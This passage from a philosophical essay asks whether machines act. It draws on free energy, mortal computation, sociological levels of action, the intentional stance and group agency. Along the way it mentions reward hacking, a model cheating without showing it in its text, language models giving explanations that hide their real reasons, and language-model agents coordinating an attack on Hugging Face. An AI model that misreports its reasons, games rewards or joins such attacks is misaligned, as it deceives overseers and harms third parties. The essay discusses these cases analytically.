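The designers choose the set points in all these machines. In *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, Rafiee and Sutton (2026) distinguish whether a system can evaluate its own behaviour from whether the standard of success is its own. The robot that cools itself does fairly well on self-evaluation, since it calculates its reward from its own temperature and charge, but its designers decided what its temperature should be.

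Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese (2022), in *The Problem of Meaning*, suggest that a machine could have a norm of its own if it minimised *expected free energy*. The term comes from the neuroscientist Karl Friston, who holds that living things persist by staying within the limited range of states that are normal for them. A fish stays in water, and a person's temperature stays near 37 °C. Free energy measures the mismatch between what a system's model of the world predicts and what the system senses. The system can reduce the mismatch by changing its model or by acting to make the predictions come true.

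Reducing free energy does not by itself make something an agent. Two pendulums hanging from the same beam may synchronise, and the same mathematics can describe each as predicting the other. Kiverstein and colleagues therefore require an agent to choose among future courses of action according to the free energy it expects from each. Such an agent favours actions that bring about its preferred outcomes or reduce its uncertainty.

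Kiverstein and colleagues use the example of other researchers' simulation of a bacterium looking for food. Real bacteria alternate between running (swimming straight ahead) and tumbling, which points them in a new direction. The simulated bacterium tumbled while it still had something to learn about the effects of tumbling, and ran when it expected a run to take it toward more food. Kiverstein and colleagues treat changes in its free energy as feedback on how well it was doing.

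Here too, someone had to give the simulated bacterium its preference for food. Kiverstein and colleagues suggest that a machine's preferences might instead come from habit. A smoker's habit sustains itself because each cigarette strengthens the pattern that leads to the next. The habit may harm the smoker's body, and it will fade if the smoker stops. A robot that acquired habits could treat situations as good or bad according to whether they allowed the habits to continue, a standard that no designer need have chosen. This suggestion fits the view of Barandiaran and colleagues that agency doesn't require metabolism.

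But a robot's habits are usually less easily lost than a smoker's. If its software stores them as numbers in a file, they will be the same after a year without use. Engineers could build a robot whose habits faded without practice. Such a robot would have something to lose, though it would not necessarily mind losing it.

### Whether a simulated need is a need

Kiverstein and colleagues acknowledge that a model of autonomy may not itself be autonomous. The simulated bacterium takes in no food and has no body to maintain. Critics often compare such models to a simulated storm, which doesn't get anyone wet. Searle made a similar comparison in the 1980 paper that introduced the Chinese Room.

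As with Müller's milk, the comparison with a storm works for some things and not for others. It fits hunger pangs or blood sugar more obviously than it fits needs. Saying that a dog needs water means that the dog will not survive without it, so the way to test a simulated need is to ask what would actually stop if the need went unmet.

However high its three needs rose, Metoyer's program would go on choosing moves until the round ended, and the next round would start with the needs back at their usual level. The storm comparison seems right about this program, because the numbers that represent its needs affect its reward but not whether it continues to exist.

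Suppose a programmer adds a rule that permanently deletes the program, along with everything it has learned, when its "energy" reaches zero. The deletion would be real, so the program would have something to lose. But it would not need energy the way a dog needs water, because the programmer could remove the rule and the program would run just as well with an energy of zero, while no rule change could stop a dog from needing water. The program does need the electricity that runs the computer, but its energy variable doesn't measure that.

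An engineer can answer the objection about simulation by making the variable a reading from a real battery. When the reading falls to zero, the machine stops without needing a rule to stop it. But a robot vacuum already has such a battery, so critics have to say instead that running out of power does not threaten the vacuum's existence, which is true, or that the vacuum controls itself in the wrong way.

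Kiefer (2025), in *On the possibility of deep alignment*, argues that biologically inspired rewards are only half of what motivation requires. A digital computer suppresses small physical fluctuations so that its code always runs in the same way. In living things, he argues, those fluctuations help to generate behaviour, and the thinking is inseparable from the physical process. He calls this "mortal" computation, because the software cannot outlast the hardware. In his view, digital agents lack motivation of their own, and one symptom is reward hacking, in which a program earns reward in a way its designers did not intend.

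Reward hacking is rather poor evidence for this view. Animals that work for saccharin are also pursuing a reward that no longer serves its purpose, and nobody doubts that they are motivated. Metoyer's program was entirely digital, and a small penalty for pressing the button was enough to make it learn its task. Kiefer's point about mortality is stronger. If engineers can copy everything a robot has learned into a new body, the robot loses much less when its old body is destroyed than a dog loses when it dies. A designer who wanted a machine to have a comparable stake in its survival would have to build it without backups.

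### From a damage counter to a body that rebuilds itself

A simulated robot might have a damage counter that goes up whenever it hits a wall, and might learn to steer to keep the count low. This meets the cybernetic definition of purpose, since the robot corrects its behaviour by feedback. It might also satisfy the standard philosophical theory of action, if the counter and the robot's model of its surroundings work together as a desire and a belief do. Davidson would still have denied that it had beliefs, because it has no language. Jonas and Jaeger would not count it as an agent, because it has no metabolism and no goal that it sustains by its own activity.

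Damage to a soft body like the one Man and Damasio describe would be real. But a car can also be damaged, so being breakable is not enough. Unlike a car, their robot would detect the damage and act to limit it. This would meet part of Barandiaran and colleagues' definition, because the robot would regulate its interactions with its surroundings in a way that helped preserve it. It would not be autonomous in their sense, because a factory would have made its skin, sensors and motors, and none of these parts would depend on the others to keep existing. Jonas would add that, apart from a few patches, the robot would persist by remaining the same matter.

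Sims is less demanding. He thinks machines may need only processes that are functionally similar to those of living things, rather than the same ones. This leaves open how similar the processes have to be, and a robot that patched its own skin would be a borderline case.

A machine that rebuilt its own body would take in material and make its parts from it, including the parts that do the making, and it would fall apart if it stopped. Such a machine would meet Barandiaran and colleagues' conditions if it also regulated its surroundings to keep this process going. It would also have what Jonas calls "needful freedom", and its goal of continuing would be its own for the same reason Jaeger gives in the case of a cell. Kiverstein and colleagues report that machines of this kind have proved difficult to design, which is why researchers turned to habits. People have made small artificial life forms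 called Xenobots, but by assembling them from living cells, so they have not had to build a metabolism.

If a critic called a body that rebuilt itself an organism and no longer a machine, the fifth premise would hold, but only by definition. It would then not show that there is anything engineers cannot build.

None of these designs would show that a machine felt anything. The damage counter can steer a simulated robot, and a cut in the skin can steer a soft robot, whether or not either one experiences anything. Even a body that rebuilt itself would not be proof of feeling, since bacteria rebuild themselves and Damasio thinks they feel nothing. Someone who holds that things matter only to beings that feel could therefore accept that such a machine was alive and still deny that anything mattered to it, though no longer on the grounds that it had nothing to lose.

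## Accounts on which machines do act

Some engineers try to meet the critics' demands by giving machines something to lose, but some philosophers and sociologists think those demands are mistaken. They define action by its effects, how others treat it, how it comes about or the reasons for it, and none of their definitions requires feeling or metabolism. Any such definition risks covering things that plainly don't act.

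### Levels of action

In *Technik und Handeln* ("Technology and Action"), the German sociologists of technology Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer reject the idea that people act while machines merely function, because people also function much of the time, in routines they barely notice. They therefore divide action into three levels. At the lowest level, something changes a state of affairs. At the middle level, it could also have done otherwise. At the highest level, terms such as "goal" and "belief" help to control the behaviour, or others use such terms to interpret it.

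A bank clerk and a cash machine both count out money, so both reach the lowest level. If a customer changes her mind halfway through and asks for a smaller sum in small notes, the clerk can adjust, but a simple cash machine will keep counting out the original sum.

Actions are also spread over many contributors. When a plane takes tourists to Tenerife, the pilot, the airline that planned the route and, for much of the way, the autopilot all fly it. After a crash, investigators divide responsibility among the pilot, the software, the engines, the maintenance crew and air traffic control. Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer think it is better to ask how much of the flying each contributor did, and at what level, than to look for a single actor.

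In *Artificial Intelligence and Social Action*, Schrape (2025) expands the scheme to five levels: effecting change, choosing among given options, generating new options, acting intentionally, and carrying knowledge from one area of life to another. His example of the last is John Boyd Dunlop, who had worked with rubber for years as a vet before he developed the air-filled bicycle tyre. Schrape puts navigation systems and generative AI on the third level. He allows that chatbots may reach the fourth in particular settings, but thinks that systems built to transfer knowledge still work in narrow domains and need a lot of outside control. The agents on the July 2026 message board, which organised themselves with a coordinator and recruiters, are stronger candidates for the fourth level than the chatbots he was considering in March 2025.

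Most of the trading algorithms described in MacKenzie's interviews choose among responses that programmers gave them, which puts them on the second level of both schemes. An algorithm that learns its own tactics reaches Schrape's third level. Language-model agents reach a higher level because words for aims and reasons help guide their behaviour. An agent may write that other agents need a certain result and then issue a command to obtain it, which almost exactly meets Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer's test for the highest level.

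The lowest level seems to add nothing to causation. A landslide that closes a road changes a state of affairs, but nobody thinks the hillside has acted. Rammert (2008), in *Where the action is*, calls this level "causality" and concedes that the vocabulary of mechanics is enough to describe simple devices. He thinks it makes sense to talk of agency only when a system's parts can behave flexibly, search for information and adjust to one another.

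The middle level has a similar problem. A deterministic program would do the same thing again in exactly the same circumstances, so in one sense it could not have done otherwise. It would have done something else in different circumstances, but so would a thermostat. Philosophers who think that people can act freely in a deterministic world face the same difficulty. Many of them answer that a person could have done otherwise if she would have responded to a good reason to do so. This answer works for a machine only if the machine responds to reasons, in which case the middle level depends on the highest.

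At the highest level, the words may be mere labels. Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer point to programs whose parts have names such as "belief", "desire" and "intention". In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott warned against being impressed by such names. He suggested that a programmer who had called a routine "UNDERSTAND" should try calling it "G0034", since the program would run just as before. Language-model agents may not mean anything by the words they use either, but the words are more than labels because their content affects what the agents do. If someone edited an agent's notes so that a request for help became a refusal, the agent would probably do something else.

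### Action in the eyes of others

Bruno Latour held that very simple things act. Schrape quotes his definition of an actor as "any thing that does modify a state of affairs by making a difference". Latour's best-known example is the mechanical door closer, which took over a porter's job. It also constrains people, since they have to get through before the door swings shut, and a heavy door keeps out anyone too weak to push it. Latour called such participants *actants*.

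This is useful advice for a sociologist deciding what to include in a description, because a door's effect on people's conduct is easy to overlook. But it doesn't distinguish a cyclist who swerves from one who skids on ice into somebody's path, since both make a difference. The dispute about machines is over what swerving involves besides making a difference.

According to Schulz-Schaeffer (2008), in *Deutung und Delegation* ("Interpretation and Delegation"), one of the two main grounds on which people attribute action to machines is that a situation resembles dealing with another person. In one online survey, nearly two thirds of respondents said they had sworn or shouted at their computer. In 2003 a man in Colorado shot his laptop four times and hung it on the wall of his bar like a hunting trophy. People usually stop interpreting machines this way as soon as they notice they are doing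 it.

The other ground for saying that machines act is delegation. A traffic light does what a police officer's arm signals used to do, and drivers respond to it in the same way. When the lights fail, an officer may take over. Collins and Kusch would say that engineers have delegated only the officer's movements. Schulz-Schaeffer argues that they have delegated the whole meaningful action, because the light's sequence embodies a choice about how traffic should flow. This is why it makes sense to call a light faulty when it shows green in all directions, but not to call a river faulty when it floods.

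Schulz-Schaeffer agrees with Weber that a device's meaning comes from the people who build and use it, but thinks that part of this meaning passes into the device itself. The possibility of malfunction does not strongly support this view, because a sundial, which does not act, also shows the wrong time if someone sets it at the wrong angle.

In *Technical Agency in Practice*, Krummheuer (2015) studied how people treat machines from moment to moment. She filmed visitors to a department store playing a guessing game with an animated character called Max. In two games, the player did not understand when Max asked whether the animal had a mane. One player raised the problem with Max, while the other turned to bystanders for help and then typed "no". The same program was a more competent partner for the first player than for the second. In another recording, a physiotherapist described a walking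 aid that kept swaying as "a bit alive". Krummheuer concludes that a machine's agency arises in interaction rather than being built in, and can change as the interaction goes on.

If action depends on people treating it as action, it is unclear in what sense machines act when no people are present. An account based on delegation still partly applies, since a traffic light goes through its sequence at an empty junction for the same purpose as at a busy one. But that account would not cover the attack on Hugging Face, which no one had delegated.

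Krummheuer's participants are human, and she accepts that people and machines contribute to interaction differently. But she studies how participants visibly treat one another rather than what they feel, so a researcher could study the July message board similarly. Agents there asked for help, assigned work and put pressure on others, which is how one treats somebody who can act. However, treating another as an actor already seems to be an action. If each agent acts only because the others treat it as acting, the explanation is circular. The same circularity threatens any account on which human action depends entirely on attribution, so critics of machine action can't use this objection only against machines.

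Daniel Dennett's view largely avoids the circle. He used the term *intentional stance* for predicting a thing's behaviour by assuming that it has beliefs and desires and will act rationally on them. Someone has to make the prediction, but Dennett thought that the pattern in the behaviour exists whether or not anyone does. He imagined Martians who could predict the movement of every particle on Earth. A woman who hears her husband say on the phone that he is bringing his boss home and will pick up some wine can predict that a car will soon arrive with two people and a bottle in it. The Martians would get the same result by an enormous calculation but would miss the pattern that made her prediction easy.

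The pattern does not depend on an observer, so the hospital robots could have aims in this sense even when nobody is watching them. Someone who knew that a robot was heading for a certain ward could predict that it would go round a trolley, wait for a lift or take another corridor, without knowing how its parts work. Dennett counted even a thermostat as a limiting case of a system with beliefs, and his opponents regard this as a reason to reject the view.

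Strasser and Wilby make a different objection in *The AI-Stance*, that the intentional stance works for a machine only within the domain its makers designed it for. The hospital robot can be said to want to reach the ward, but there is no point in asking what it would give up to get there. But treating it only as a device with a fixed function leaves out the goal-directed way it deals with obstacles. They propose an intermediate stance for such machines, though only where people interact with them, and leave to later research whether it also suits machines that interact with each other. A language-model agent has a much wider domain, so their objection has less force against the agents on the message board.

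### Ways to exclude a thermostat

On other accounts, whether a system acts depends on how it works, and the usual test case is the thermostat. A good account should explain either why a thermostat does not act or why it is harmless to say that it does.

In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, Patrick Butlin (2024) argues that programs trained by reinforcement learning are agents in a minimal sense. Such a program interacts with its surroundings over many steps and has learned from feedback which outputs bring reward in the long run. A thermostat also affects the room and registers the new temperature, but it doesn't learn, so if it overheats the room, it will keep doing so. Butlin adds that programs which use a model of their surroundings to predict and compare possible results can plausibly be said to act for reasons.

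An engineer could, however, write by hand the same rule that a trained robot has learned and install it in a second robot. The two would behave identically, at least until the first learned something new, but on Butlin's account only the first would be an agent. Butlin could reply that the first robot turns left at a certain door because turning left has worked, while the second does so because an engineer wrote the instruction. This is a real difference in why they turn left, but it is less clear whether it makes the first robot's turn more its own doing than the second's.

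Leonard Dung (2024), in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, describes systems along several dimensions instead of drawing a single line: how goal-directed and autonomous they are, how directly they can affect the world, how well they can plan for the long term, and whether they can act for reasons. A thermostat affects the world directly and has a goal of sorts, but ranks near the bottom on everything else. A chess program plans very well but can only move pieces. This is a good way to compare machines, but it doesn't give a yes-or-no answer to whether a robot's swerve was its own doing. Dung could fairly reply that there may be no sharper answer, just as there may be no exact day on which a child starts to act for reasons.

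Luciano Floridi, co-author of the proposal about the wall-following robot, holds that artificial intelligence is agency without intelligence. In his view, engineers have found ways for machines to do things successfully without understanding what they are doing. In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), he and Jeff Sanders say that an agent must interact with its surroundings, change its state without an immediate outside stimulus (which they call autonomy), and change its operating rules through experience. An ordinary thermostat is not autonomous in this sense, because it switches only when the temperature changes.

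But some thermostats now turn the heating on at set times and learn when a household gets up. These seem to pass all three tests. Floridi could accept this, since agency in his sense involves no mental life. He and Sanders also hold that whether something is an agent depends on which of its features one considers. They discuss a machine made of matchboxes that learns to play noughts and crosses. It seems to change its strategy if one sees only its moves, but someone who knows the method sees it follow the same rule throughout. This makes agency depend on the observer again, and critics can say that the learning is only in the description.

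Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, also argues that feedback is not enough for agency. Feedback explains how a system pursues a target that is already active, but not how the system determines which of several targets deserves attention now. For Ferreira, agency requires perception, commitments, a way to weigh what matters in the situation, limits on what the system may do, and feedback. A thermostat does no weighing because it has only one target. The paper is purely theoretical and comes from an AI company. It gives no reason to think that weighing priorities requires feeling. Unlike the three conditions of Barandiaran and colleagues, none of these accounts requires a system to keep itself in existence.

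### Reasons that explain behaviour

Many of these accounts appeal to reasons. In *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, later published with Tae Wan Kim as co-author, Hooker (2018) defines an action as behaviour that can be explained both by causes, such as brain chemistry or a program, and by reasons that it is sensible to attribute to the one who behaves. A hiccup has only causes. Holding one's breath to stop the hiccups can also be explained by reasons, such as finding them annoying and having heard that this is a cure. Hooker does not count a mosquito as an agent, because there are no reasons one could sensibly attribute to it for biting.

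Hooker imagines a household robot that has not done the dishes. When its owner asks why, it answers that its joints are starting to rust and a mechanic has advised it to avoid water until it gets a protective coating. If the owner can routinely talk to the robot in this way, Hooker thinks it is rational to regard it as an agent, even if it has no emotions and the owner could predict everything it does from its program. Véliz would object that rust cannot give the robot a reason to avoid water if it doesn't mind rusting.

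Hooker's account faces a harder case when the robot's explanation is false. Suppose the logs show that the robot's dishwashing routine had crashed and that its language software generated the story about rust afterwards. The story is still coherent, and an owner who has not seen the logs would be sensible to believe it. If action depends only on which reasons it is sensible to attribute, the robot acted from the owner's point of view but not from that of an engineer who has read the logs.

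The obvious remedy is to require that the reasons made a difference, as Davidson's causal theory does. Hooker is wary of causal theories, partly because they seem to leave no role for the agent. He could adopt a more modest condition, that the robot would behave differently if the reason were removed. An owner could check this by having the robot coated against rust and seeing whether it then does the dishes. If it still leaves them in the sink, the rust was probably not its reason.

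Language models sometimes give explanations that fail this kind of test. Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, rearranged the examples in a prompt so that the right answer was always option A. The models became more likely to choose A on new questions but hardly ever mentioned the pattern when explaining their choices. These were early models, but the steering experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5, where a model could cheat out of "desperation" without any sign of it in its text, suggest that the problem remains.

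People also give reasons that did not produce their behaviour. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking shoppers to choose the best of four pairs of stockings, which were in fact identical. The shoppers tended to pick the pair on the far right, but they explained their choice by its quality. They were wrong about why they had chosen that pair, yet they certainly chose it. So an agent may have acted even if its stated reasons did not produce its behaviour, although its statement is then no longer evidence that it acted. Investigators would have to look for other reasons by changing the circumstances and observing what the agent does. If no reason anyone could attribute to the agent ever made a difference to what it did, its behaviour would have causes but no reasons, whatever explanations it gave.

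Hooker also makes the surprising claim that unethical behaviour is never action. If everyone lied whenever it was convenient, nobody would believe the lies. He therefore thinks that a person who lies for convenience has contradictory reasons, and so no real explanation of the second kind. On this view, neither the attack on Hugging Face nor a burglary is an action. One can accept that actions have two explanations without accepting Hooker's claim about unethical behaviour.

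### Companies and committees

In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that some companies, courts and other organisations are agents in their own right. They define an agent as a system that represents how things are, has motivations about how things should be, and acts to bring the two together. Their introductory example is a small robot that moves around a table and sets fallen cylinders upright. A company meets the same conditions through its procedures, although it has no living body and, List has argued, probably no experiences of its own.

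List and Pettit reject the view that only the members of a group act. To see why, suppose that three managers will buy more robots for the hospital if the robots are both safe and affordable.

| | Safe? | Affordable? | Buy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First manager | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second manager | Yes | No | No |
| Third manager | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the managers vote directly on the purchase, it fails by two votes to one. But the committee would then be on record as believing that the robots meet both conditions while refusing to buy them. The committee can avoid this inconsistency by voting on the two conditions and letting the decision follow, but then the hospital buys the robots although most of the managers think it should not. List and Pettit conclude that one cannot simply infer a group's attitudes from those of its members. This answers Weber, who held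 that organisations are only patterns in what individuals do, though he could reply that individuals still cast every vote.

The hospital may count as acting only because the committee's members are human. The managers understand what "safe" means, and presumably they care whether a robot runs into a patient. If language models replaced them one at a time and voted the same way, the committee's procedure and decisions would stay the same. List and Pettit would have little reason to say that the hospital had stopped acting. A critic could say that it had, because the votes no longer expressed anyone's concern.

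The critic's reply is reasonable, but it changes the argument. The case against machines requires that whatever acts must itself feel the condition of a living body. If a company acts, it would be enough for some of its parts to feel this. By that standard, the hospital robots could share in action too, because they belong to an organisation full of people who care whether the linen arrives. The same reasoning would not apply to the July agents' attack, since nobody at OpenAI wanted it.

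### The corridor and the message board

The table applies each account to the two robots that make way for each other in the corridor and to the language-model agents on the July message board. Few of these writers discuss such cases directly, so most of the answers are inferences from their definitions.

| Account | Corridor robots | Message-board agents |
|---|---|---|
| Latour | Act, as does a door closer | Act |
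| Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer | Middle level; the highest if people interpret them as having goals | Highest level |
| Schrape | Third of five levels, if they work out new routes | Fourth, at least in this setting |
| Schulz-Schaeffer | Act for the hospital, in place of porters | Act on their assigned tasks; delegation does not cover the attack |
| Krummheuer | Act while others treat them as acting | Act, if machines can treat one another as acting |
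| Dennett | Have simple aims, if this helps to predict them | Have aims |
| Butlin | Act if they learned their manoeuvres from feedback | Probably act, since training rewarded their models |
| Dung | Limited agency, with little planning | More agency, especially in planning |
| Floridi | Act if they also learn | Act, whether or not they understand |
| Ferreira | Doubtful, unless they weigh priorities | Probably act |
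| Hooker | Do not act if no reasons can sensibly be attributed to them | Act where reasons explain what they do, but not in the attack |
| List and Pettit | Each is a simple agent | Each is probably an agent, and the group might be |

The accounts differ more about the robots than about the message-board agents. Several answers for the robots depend on facts about their software that nobody could learn by watching them pass. Butlin would count the robots as agents if they had learned to give way, but not if a programmer had written the same manoeuvre.

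For the message-board agents, it is harder to say whether the group acted than whether its members did. The group had a shared aim and a division of labour, which is much of what List and Pettit look for. It is less clear that it had any way to keep its judgements consistent, as the committee does by voting on the conditions first.

The naming game is a clearer case. As with the committee's decision, examining each member separately would not always reveal the population's preferred letter. But the population did not represent anything or try to bring anything about. If two halves of it had settled on different letters, each agent would have registered its own lost points, but the population as a whole would not have registered a disagreement.
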